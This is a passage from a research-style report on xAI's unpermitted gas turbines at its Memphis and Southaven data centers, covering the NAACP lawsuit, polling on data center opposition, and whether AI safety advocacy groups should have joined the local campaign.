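The plan closely resembles the one in Southaven, including the use of temporary turbines until permanent ones replace them. However, SpaceX applied for authorization this time instead of relying on an exemption. It may have done so because of the lawsuit, or simply because Texas offers a quick permit, whereas in Mississippi the exemption was quicker.

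### Planned gas, burned gas and unpermitted gas

People often cite the amount of gas power planned for data centers as evidence that Colossus is the norm. The Better Data Center Project, working with Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP against xAI, has identified 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build for their own data centers. Cleanview counts more than 115 gigawatts. The first figure is probably higher because the project combined several databases, including Cleanview's.

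On-site gas is becoming normal, but most of these plants don't exist yet. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), Cleanview found 4.9 gigawatts in operation and 15.8 under construction. Fortune (2026) warns that developers are unlikely to build all of the rest. xAI still accounts for much of the capacity now running. The temporary turbines left at Southaven after the August retirements have a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, equal to roughly 30% of Cleanview's operating total.

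The Better Data Center Project has also studied Anthropic alone. It estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at the US data centers where Anthropic has contracted for capacity, and that inefficient turbines and engines will make up 80% of the on-site gas capacity. It expects emissions from all of Anthropic's electricity use at these sites to reach 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028. Its middle estimate is 32 million, close to the 31.1 million tons that California's power plants emitted in 2024.

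Some of this depends on the study's method. It assumes that gas and coal plants will meet all of Anthropic's new demand on the grid, because wind and solar farms can't increase their output when a new customer arrives. That is a reasonable way to estimate the emissions a new data center adds, but the study's figures for Google, Microsoft and Meta reflect the average mix of power on the local grid instead. The claim that Anthropic could exceed all three combined is true only near the top of the range, and it compares a forecast for 2028 with the other companies' emissions in 2025.

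Joshi argues that "most apples are bad apples" and that panic and impatience drive the whole industry's growth. He is largely right about fuel and haste. OpenAI and Meta are both building gas plants because they don't want to wait for the grid.

But Joshi moves between two complaints, that xAI's new turbines would raise the climate footprint of Colossus 2 from 3.1 million to 5.1 million tons a year, and that the turbines have no permits. A permit would not have changed that footprint much, because catalytic controls remove nitrogen oxides but do almost nothing about carbon dioxide. A fully permitted plant can therefore still do great damage to the climate.

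The Environmental Integrity Project studied 74 gas plants planned for US data centers. Together they could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases and 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch. That averages about 9 million tons of greenhouse gases and 600 tons of nitrogen oxides per plant. If Southaven ran full time at its summer size, it would emit an estimated 7 million to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases and 4,400 to 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Its greenhouse gas emissions would be slightly below average, but it could emit seven to nine times as much nitrogen oxide as the average plant. The planned plants may pollute more than their developers say, though probably not by that much.

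Claims that the industry builds without permits also tend to rely on the Memphis case. Food & Water Watch writes that some data centers build gas plants with no air permit, and its example is the 35 turbines at Colossus 1. Opponents have been looking hard for a similar case involving another frontier developer, and none seems to have become public, though one could exist.

### What the comparison means for safety advocates

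Careful and careless AI developers get their power in mostly similar ways. OpenAI came second in the summer safety grades and Meta fourth, and both rely on gas plants that they or their suppliers have divided into smaller projects. Anthropic came first and rents from xAI. An advocate would therefore learn almost nothing about whether a company tests its models properly from the fact that it burns gas or keeps its emissions just under a threshold.

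Running large turbines without a permit is rarer, so it could reveal more about a developer. xAI is the only frontier developer known to have done it, and it has the lowest safety score of any American company in the index. That fits the theory that developers who are careless about permits are also careless about AI safety, but it is a single case. DeepSeek and Mistral scored even lower, and neither has had a comparable dispute over power. Advocates also have direct evidence about xAI's safety practices, including its late framework and weak thresholds, and the turbines add little to that.

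The federal government may soon make part of xAI's conduct ordinary. The EPA has proposed letting data centers, power plants and factories complete major construction before they have air permits, though they would still need the permits before they start operating. Earthjustice's *Health and Green Groups Tell EPA* describes the proposal and reports that tens of thousands of people commented on it.

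## What AI safety advocates did and said about Memphis

No AI safety group appears to have taken part publicly in the campaign against xAI's turbines. Searches for eight groups alongside Memphis, Southaven and the turbines found no lawsuit, court brief, public comment, joint letter, protest or shared event. The eight were PauseAI and Stop AI, which protest to halt the development of advanced AI; ControlAI and Encode, which lobby lawmakers; the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which combine research with advocacy; and the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, which had already criticized xAI's safety practices. The searches also found no grant to a Memphis group from the main funders of AI safety work.

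AI safety advocates' public silence doesn't rule out their involvement. A PauseAI volunteer could have been among the 1,700 people who commented on the Memphis permit or the 300 who came to the Southaven hearing, and a safety donor could have given money to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) without announcing it.

Involvement in the legal cases is easier to check because the parties are named. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* and the NAACP's announcement of the 2025 permit appeal in Memphis list no AI safety group among the plaintiffs or lawyers.

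Protesters blocked the entrance to Colossus 1 on May 1, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced its lease. *Protesters block entrance to xAI's Memphis data center* (LaGrone, 2026) described them as environmental activists who objected to the turbines, although the protest was an obvious one for Stop AI to join, since that group has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

Safety groups were working on other things. PauseAI US scheduled its biggest event of the year, a conference on grassroots lobbying, for April 11–14 in Washington, and the NAACP sued xAI on April 14. In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI likewise tells them to recruit volunteers, plan events and schedule meetings with congressional offices.

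### What safety advocates wrote

Neither LessWrong nor the Effective Altruism Forum, the two main websites where safety advocates debate each other, seems to have published a post mainly about the turbines. The field's newsletters don't seem to have done so either, though a passing mention in a long weekly roundup would be easy to miss. Forum contributors discussed a national bill to halt data center construction, and some worried that AI safety would become a partisan cause, though opposition to data centers had not yet become one. Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a staunch Trump supporter, had urged lawmakers to regulate the industry aggressively.

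The clearest comment from a safety advocate is a passing mention by Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and is best known for disputing claims about its environmental impact. He wrote in 2026 that companies often build training sites far from neighbors who might block them, "with the exception of xAI's Colossus in Memphis", but did not discuss the permits.

People who follow AI closely could easily have heard about the dispute. In June 2025 Willison, who writes about AI but is not a safety advocate, said that Memphis should be the biggest environmental scandal in AI.

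| Kind of involvement | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|
| Joint action with local opponents | None found |
| Public support for their campaign | None found |
| Comment without action | Masley |
| Nothing found | PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and the main safety funders |

Tarbell Grants supported TIME's article on the air in Memphis. This is the closest thing to a grant to the local opponents, but paying for reporting is different from backing one side of the dispute.

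### The AI Now Institute and the limits of the label

One national AI policy group, the AI Now Institute, did address the Memphis dispute. The institute was founded in 2017, studies the power of technology companies and takes no money from corporate donors, according to *The Data Center Storm* (Finn, 2026), a set of slides for a webinar on how to fight data centers. Amba Kak of AI Now co-hosted the Computer Says Maybe live show in 2025 at which KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution spoke. The institute also publishes a toolkit for local campaigns, with proposals on air pollution, noise, tax breaks and moratoriums. In August 2026 it co-hosted a workshop, *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!*, with case studies from local organizers.

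The toolkit's introduction, AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, uses Boxtown as an example and says that xAI operates 35 turbines there without pollution controls or adequate permits. This was out of date, since the county had permitted 15 turbines with controls in July 2025 and the page cites sources from as late as November 2025.

AI Now publicly supported the Memphis campaign by giving it a platform and publicity, but it doesn't appear to have joined the legal cases.

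Counting AI Now as a safety group would change the answer to whether safety advocates helped in Memphis, but its main concern differs from theirs. In its toolkit, AI Now calls the AI boom speculative and describes AI as "largely used to surveil everyday people". At the live show, Kak said that the communities fighting data centers see AI as "continuity, not rupture" in a longer history of environmental racism and corporate exploitation. Safety advocates, by contrast, expect AI to become powerful enough to break with everything before it. When Kak asked the panelists how harms from AI figured in their organizing, they talked about border surveillance, facial recognition and military contracts, and nobody mentioned losing control of an AI system.

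Two public catalogs of harm from AI include the turbines because they count exhaust from powering an AI system as a harm from AI. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has an AI-generated entry from August 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024). The AI Incident Database lists the turbines as Incident 1144, and its reports on the incident include The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026).

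Safety groups have also joined coalitions with organizations whose main concern is corporate power. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did staff of the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Public Citizen, Common Cause, the American Federation of Teachers and the Tech Oversight Project also signed it. Individual signers range from Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon.

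None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions data centers, electricity or pollution. As of May 2026, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network had signed it, but the NAACP, the SELC, Earthjustice and all the Memphis groups had not. The principle that "AI corporations should not be exempted from regulatory oversight" still fits the turbine dispute well. The signers presumably had rules about AI models in mind, but xAI's opponents could have quoted that line to the permit board in Mississippi.

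### Whom the local opponents turned to

There is no public sign that anyone in Memphis or Southaven asked a safety group for help or turned one down. Local opponents found allies mostly among environmental groups, civil rights groups and other towns with data centers. Keshaun Pearson appeared on Convergence's *Organizers vs. Big Data w/ Myaisha Hayes, Vivek Bharathan, Keshaun Pearson* with an organizer from Tucson and the head of movement building at MediaJustice, which campaigns on technology and racial justice. The student group Tigers Against Pollution canvassed with The Equity Alliance, according to the Memphis Flyer. The NAACP held a briefing and forum for people in Indiana, where Google is planning a data center.

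Pearson's invitation was broad enough to include safety advocates. At the live show he told the audience that even people with no data center nearby "should still be involved in a data center fight". He wanted them to knock on doors, make phone calls and put pressure on officials. He warned that nobody could "theorize enough" to bring real change. That message may not appeal to a movement with so many researchers.

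He also said he talks about health because the message unites people, since everyone in Memphis knows somebody with asthma or allergies. It would be much harder to win over a neighborhood meeting with a warning about superintelligence, and such a warning would not help a legal case about nitrogen oxides.

The opponents' broader arguments are about power and accountability. A Memphis participant in an oral history by The New Republic said the dispute "goes beyond a permitting issue and gets into a democracy issue". Oil & Gas Watch listed Grok's sexualized images of women and minors as part of the same fight as the turbines and the threat to drinking water. This connects the behavior of xAI's models to the local dispute, but through a harm that has already happened.

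### The proposals for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez came closest to joining the causes of AI safety advocates and local opponents. In February 2026, Sanders's office said that environmental damage was not the only reason to stop building data centers. On March 25, the two lawmakers announced a bill to halt construction until Congress passes national safeguards. VTDigger (2026) reported that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race".

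The bill would keep the moratorium in place until AI is safe, its economic gains reach workers, and data centers do not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. A safety advocate could support it for the first condition and a resident of Southaven for the third. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes the 2023 open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. The announcement names Elon Musk as a signer and quotes his remark that he would slow AI down if he could. It doesn't mention what his company was doing in Memphis, and it lists no endorsements from safety advocates or local opponents.

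The safety language had softened by June 24, when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill. In March, the summary of the first condition covered threats to "the future of humanity". The same passage in her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers to "long-term economic and social stability", although Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm". This announcement doesn't mention the turbines either. As her office describes it, the bill would stop xAI from expanding its data centers but would not shut down turbines already running.

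Representative Steve Cohen, whose district included Memphis, had once praised Musk's "smart decision to locate his supercomputer in Memphis", according to People's World's *xAI’s dirty truth*, but by June 2026 he was cosponsoring a bill to halt such projects. In August Justin Pearson, the state representative who has opposed xAI from the start, won the Democratic nomination for the seat with the same number as Cohen's by 40 points, according to his campaign's *Get to Know Justin J. Pearson*. His race would have been a natural time for safety groups to contact a leader of the local opposition, but no such contact seems to be public.

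Most of the organized pressure for a moratorium comes from outside AI safety. Weinschenk, a researcher at the Uptime Institute, reported that more than 230 advocacy groups asked Congress for one in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the best-known backers of a 500-group coalition against unchecked construction are Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, though safety groups could be among the hundreds of smaller members. Truthout's coverage of the calls for a moratorium emphasized electricity and water.

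### Why safety advocates stayed away

None of the groups has published a reason for staying out of Memphis, so any explanation is partly a guess.

Geography and money are the weakest explanations. The Future of Life Institute did leave Tennessee and Mississippi out of its $8 million advertising campaign, which Dawn (2026) reported was aimed at Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. But Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, was advertising in Tennessee the week in February 2026 when the NAACP told xAI it would sue over Southaven. The ad supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national framework for AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Distance didn't deter Earthjustice, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. Groups that can spend millions on advertising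 could also have afforded an expert witness or a few air monitors.

Doubts about the environmental claims are more plausible. Masley has spent more than a year showing that popular statistics about data centers are wrong, and he writes that AI safety groups, to his knowledge, don't spread them. Some claims about Memphis also need correcting. At the live show, Pearson said the turbines had raised the community's nitrogen oxide levels by 79% in one year. That figure was the rise in one peak reading beside the data center, not in the average. When the NAACP first threatened to sue in June 2025, Semafor noted there was limited data to prove harmful emissions.

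A careful person could have stayed out of the argument about health for that reason, at least until better satellite evidence from Southaven appeared in 2026. But the opponents' legal claim depended on the definition of a stationary source, not on air measurements, and anyone could check that definition in August 2024.

Some safety groups also have ties to developers. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, a quarter of what the group says it has raised (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and Anthropic now depends on data centers it leases from xAI. The director of the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety. These ties might make either group reluctant to campaign against the turbines. They explain little about PauseAI, which wants every frontier developer to stop, and Anthropic's lease can't explain why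 safety advocates were silent for almost two years before it.

The most convincing explanation is that safety groups concentrate on laws about AI models, not on air permits. They do work on issues other than catastrophe. On April 15, the day after the NAACP sued, AI safety organizations joined children's safety and disability rights groups in The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), which urged Democrats in Congress to disavow the endorsement from an AI industry super PAC. Because that PAC supports a ban on state AI laws, the letter had a clear connection to how governments regulate models, which the dispute about trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi lacked.

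The dispute's connection to AI safety became much clearer in June 2026, when the Justice Department claimed it had the power to end the NAACP's lawsuit. That power could also apply to private suits over future AI safety rules. A safety group could have filed a brief on the claim without discussing asthma or nitrogen oxides, but none appears to have done so.

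## Whether a joint campaign in Memphis would have served both sides

Staying out of Memphis was a mistake for AI safety groups only if joining would have done some good. Masley has made a detailed argument against relying on campaigns of this kind. In his 2026 essay he judges the backlash against data centers to be neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, for four main reasons:

1. Most opponents object to the buildings and their local effects, and few mention anything like the risks that safety advocates worry about.
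2. Companies that meet resistance in one county build in another. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.
3. Most restrictions affect the running of finished models, which makes AI slower and more expensive for the public. Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no case in which opponents blocked one.
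4. A politician who bans data centers can take credit for being tough on AI, so a later bill to regulate the models themselves may look unnecessary.

Masley calls these opinions "not-super-confident". He says he could be badly wrong if local opposition leads to a national moratorium, combined with export controls to keep China from catching up. He was also writing about the whole country, and he treats Colossus, with its angry neighbors, as an exception among training sites.

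### What people object to

Local opponents in Memphis and Southaven fit Masley's first point, since they talk mostly about air quality, noise and the lack of consultation. National polls also support the point, but their results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 71% of respondents opposed a local AI data center, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. The margin of error was four points (Washington Times, 2026). Gallup then asked a separate panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise.

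AI came up much less often. In a companion essay, Masley notes that 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it. Gallup did not publish the overlap between these groups, so the share who mentioned AI is between 14% and 27%.

People are much more likely to choose AI from a list than to mention it unprompted. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 43.7% of all respondents, not just opponents, would think about job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5% about AI changing society for the worse. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", but close to 80% of them said they had considered all five factors on a list that included AI development.

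| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Jones, March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | Favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% oppose |
| Gallup, in Jones, April | 2,054 adults | Reasons, in their own words | 14–27% of opponents mention AI |
| Verasight, May 13–18 | 1,000 people | What they would think about, from a list | 43.7% choose job losses from AI or automation |
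| Heatmap, in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" | 75% oppose |

The trend also supports Masley. Only 42% opposed a nearby data center when Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, polled people in August 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI were behind the backlash, that share should have risen too. But many people were already worried about AI, and data centers may have given them something local to oppose.

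Not every poll finds majority opposition to data centers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a Milltown survey in which 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. Only 8% of the opponents knew of one nearby. National polls therefore mostly record the views of people who, unlike Southaven residents, don't live beside a data center.

Opposition to data centers extended to voters in the November 2026 elections. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what Colossus 2 can draw.

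None of the measures was in Tennessee or Mississippi. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) nevertheless traces the national movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged xAI. The ballots can't show why people voted as they did. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mahoney that people he met at their doors almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction as voters' concerns.

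AI safety advocates would find little concern about superintelligence among local opponents in Memphis. This difference in motives would make it harder to agree on a shared message, but it matters less for the NAACP's lawsuit, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI.

### Whether xAI could just build elsewhere

Campaigns to block a proposed data center can work, at least locally. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counted at least 25 canceled projects in 2025. That count doesn't show how many of the developers built elsewhere.

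Part of Masley's second point does fit Memphis, since some of the turbines there may have moved to Southaven. Stricter enforcement could easily push xAI's next data center to Texas, where SpaceX is already planning a gas plant.

Colossus 2, however, is already running, and xAI trains Grok there. The company can't respond to a court order by choosing a different county, as it could with a site it hadn't built yet. If Judge Brown orders the turbines off, the NAACP will have interrupted work at one of the few campuses where companies train frontier models, something Masley had not seen any opponent of data centers do.

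### What an injunction would do to Grok's training

Earthjustice (2026) and the Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the NAACP, requested a preliminary injunction that would stop the unpermitted turbines until they have permits and pollution controls. It would not limit Grok or cover the permanent plant. The NAACP's lawyers call permits and controls "costs of doing business". They argue that if the turbines keep running during the case, other companies will learn that they can build first and pay a penalty later.

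xAI predicts a disaster. An abrupt loss of power would mean that "Grok would largely cease to function", it told the court, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). The federal government has emphasized training instead. It argues that any delay in developing and training Grok would directly threaten national security, as Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power* reported.

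How bad the effect would be depends on what could replace the lost power, and xAI has several options:

- **Permits for the existing turbines:** Mississippi took about seven months to permit the permanent plant. At that pace, xAI would get permits for the temporary turbines after July 2027, when the state requires the last of them to stop anyway. An order to wait for permits would therefore probably close them for good.
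- **The permanent plant:** xAI had at least 27 of these turbines under construction in July. At their average size, 27 would supply about 790 megawatts, compared with the roughly 946 that Colossus 2's hardware could draw. If all 27 are running, an injunction might cost xAI a fraction of its computing. If few are, it could stop most of it.
- **The grid:** Musk's promised connection of almost a gigawatt would solve the problem, but it has no public completion date, and the present supply is far smaller.
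- **The cleaner temporary turbines:** A judge could let the 14 turbines with catalytic controls keep running. At the average size of the first 27 turbines, they would supply about 300 megawatts. But 13 of them must stop on December 31, so from January this compromise would need the state's cooperation too.
- **A move:** xAI's obvious backup would be Colossus 1, but Anthropic's contract ties up all of it until about April 2027. Renting enough computers from someone else would be expensive and slow while computing power is scarce.

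If power did run short, xAI would have to decide what to switch off. Masley expects restrictions to hurt the running of models more than their training, but at Colossus 2 the company would make that choice. It would have a reason to cut training first, because Anthropic pays rent and the Pentagon is a customer xAI will not want to lose, whereas training the next Grok brings in no money until it is finished. But Musk might keep training and let Grok's users wait, since a developer that stops training falls behind.

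The timing of an injunction matters even more. The state has already ordered a shutdown, and an injunction in January 2027 could bring it forward by about six months at most. When the NAACP asked for an injunction in May 2026, the permanent plant was further from completion, and an order then could have deprived xAI of much of a year's training. An injunction's possible effect on Grok has been shrinking since the court postponed the August 24 hearing.

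Slowing xAI would do little to slow AI as a whole, because the other frontier developers would keep training. It could still appeal to safety advocates who consider xAI the least careful American developer and want it to fall behind the others. But the order could also take computing power from Anthropic, which many of these advocates trust more.

### Whether the permit fight competes with rules on AI models

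Masley's fourth point has some support in Ohio. Trapnell reported that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making data centers central to his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". His victory gives other candidates a reason to try the same thing, though it doesn't show that the issue decided the race or that he will now ignore AI models.

Unlike a campaign for legislation, the Mississippi lawsuit doesn't require legislators to choose between a bill on turbines and a bill on dangerous models, because the plaintiffs are asking a judge to apply an existing law. But time and money are still limited, and a safety group with two lobbyists would have to take one off other work to work on Memphis.

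Masley also worries that safety advocates would lose credibility by repeating false statistics about data centers. That is a good reason to check every number, but not to avoid the Memphis dispute, because the opponents' legal case is strong enough without exaggeration. Masley himself lists a 2025 news story about xAI in Memphis among the most influential coverage of data centers, and calls its subject "one of the biggest real problems" at any recent data center.

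### The case for joining

Residents of Southaven and AI safety advocates both need outsiders to be able to check what xAI is doing. Residents want to know how many turbines are running and what they emit, while safety advocates want to know how much computing a developer is using and whether it has tested the resulting model. Some of the same records would help both groups. For example, residents could use hourly turbine data to estimate their exposure to pollution, and safety advocates could use it to estimate roughly how much computing Colossus 2 is doing, though not what xAI is training on it.

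Masley points out that AI governance is lucky that frontier models need a few enormous campuses, which give off so much heat that outsiders can find them. The monitoring and reporting that come with an air permit would give outsiders more information about these sites. Heatmap found that a lack of transparency is also consistently among the top five concerns of data center opponents elsewhere.

Both sides also benefit when private groups can enforce laws. The Justice Department's theory threatens such enforcement of air permits and future AI safety rules.

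Nobody seems to have published the case for a joint campaign in Memphis specifically. The closest version is a May opinion article in The Guardian (2026), which treats resistance to data centers as leverage for democratic control of AI and for safety rules. In *The data center bankshot*, the political scientist Karpf says he thinks neither the White House nor Congress will listen to people who dislike where AI is going, so a fight over data centers is an imperfect but "perfectly functional vehicle" for their anger. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues to safety advocates that everyday economic worries could bring extreme risks into politics. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people's focus on immediate problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

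Other writers sympathize with the opponents but doubt that data centers are the right target. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking them "a tempting shortcut" and says the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, consider the local complaints legitimate but fear that they distract from the wealth and political influence of AI companies. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

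The Memphis case partly supports the skeptics, because an NAACP victory would bring no safety rule closer. If the NAACP wins everything it wants, xAI will have permits, catalysts and perhaps a large fine, but it will be as free as before to release a model without testing it. The NAACP has also won the main rulings so far without help from safety groups, so the precedent those groups might want is already forming.

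That leaves a narrower but still reasonable case for joining. The precedent is not secure until the Fifth Circuit rules, and the injunction will depend partly on questions about AI computing that environmental lawyers don't usually handle.

### What local opponents would gain and risk

Earthjustice represents its clients free of charge, according to its *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), so the local opponents probably don't need money for lawyers. A donation would be better spent on air monitoring, since it is still sparse around the Southaven plant.

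Technical knowledge could be more valuable to the local opponents than money. xAI's best argument against an injunction is its prediction that one would harm Grok and its users. Someone who understands AI data centers could estimate how much power Grok needs to answer questions and how much goes to training, and assess whether a training run can stop and restart from a saved copy. Developers save copies regularly, so a pause need not destroy the work. If xAI could keep its chatbot and its military service running by delaying its next model, a judge might see the balance of harms differently.

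Safety groups would add less to the campaign's national reach. The NAACP is much better known than any of them, and national environmental groups already use Colossus as an example, as Food & Water Action does in *The People Have Spoken*. But safety groups could reach some people the NAACP may not, such as AI researchers and Anthropic's staff.

The largest risk of a joint campaign is that it could muddle the NAACP's message. The NAACP's case depends on people such as Stephaine Norvell and Tracey Thornton, who live less than a mile from the turbines. According to the request that Earthjustice helped file, Norvell and her husband have both survived cancer and have heart conditions, and Thornton now keeps his garage door closed because of the pollution. A safety group without members breathing that air would struggle to show the kind of injury a plaintiff needs. If it campaigned beside the NAACP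 to stop Grok's training, xAI could tell the judge that the lawsuit was really an attempt to shut down AI. The government already says the suit threatens the country's AI, and that argument would be easier to make if the NAACP had a partner that hoped for this outcome.

Money from safety donors could also cause trouble. No Memphis group appears to have said publicly whether it would accept any, but KeShaun Pearson's criticism of technology wealth suggests that he, at least, would want to know where it came from. Since May 2026, residents have had reason to ask whether a safety group's donors profit from the data centers the residents are fighting, given Anthropic's lease and its funding of an AI safety campaign group.

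### Three ways to cooperate

Safety advocates could have campaigned jointly with local opponents, supported only the permit claim, worked separately while sharing information, or stayed silent.

| Form of cooperation | What local opponents would get | What safety advocates would get | Main problem in Memphis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint campaign | Volunteers, money and publicity | Local trust and a larger public | Conflicting demands, and a lawsuit that looks like an attack on AI |
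| Support for the permit claim only | Expert evidence and legal briefs | A stronger precedent for private enforcement | It wouldn't require xAI to test its models |
| Separate work with shared information | Better estimates of power use | Public records about a frontier training site | Small effect unless someone uses the information |

A joint campaign looks like the worst fit. The Memphis groups disagree among themselves about whether they want no data center or a cleaner one. A safety group that wants to halt frontier training would have to drop its main demand or ask its partners to adopt it. PauseAI would gain the most from months without training at Colossus 2, but its public support could also damage the lawsuit more than any other group's would.

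Joint campaigning might have worked better in the summer of 2024, when the opponents needed people at hearings and Anthropic had no connection to the site. Even then, safety advocates would have had to accept a supporting role. McCoy's point is relevant because people who care about their air may well listen to a neighbor's worries about AI once that neighbor has helped them. Building that trust takes longer than one court case, and helping only to get a chance to talk about AI would be a poor basis for cooperation.

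Supporting the permit claim fits the facts much better. A safety group could have backed the opponents' reading of the law in 2024, or filed a brief in 2026 disputing the government's power to dismiss the case. An expert could still give evidence on how an injunction would affect Grok. None of this requires residents to care about superintelligence or safety advocates to exaggerate the health effects. A group funded by Anthropic would have to disclose that funding, and might be wiser to leave the evidence on computing to an independent expert.

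The benefit to AI safety would have been modest, so a group with a good chance of passing a law on model testing should probably have worked on that instead. But a few people can write a legal brief in weeks, so doing so would have been worthwhile for groups that already work on enforcement or corporate accountability.

Sharing information would be even easier. Safety researchers study satellite images to estimate how much computing a site can do, and the opponents' lawyers use records requests to collect turbine inventories and running hours, so each group could check the other's work. When xAI tells a court that it can't spare a turbine, or tells the public that only some are running, researchers with both sets of records would be better able to check the claim.
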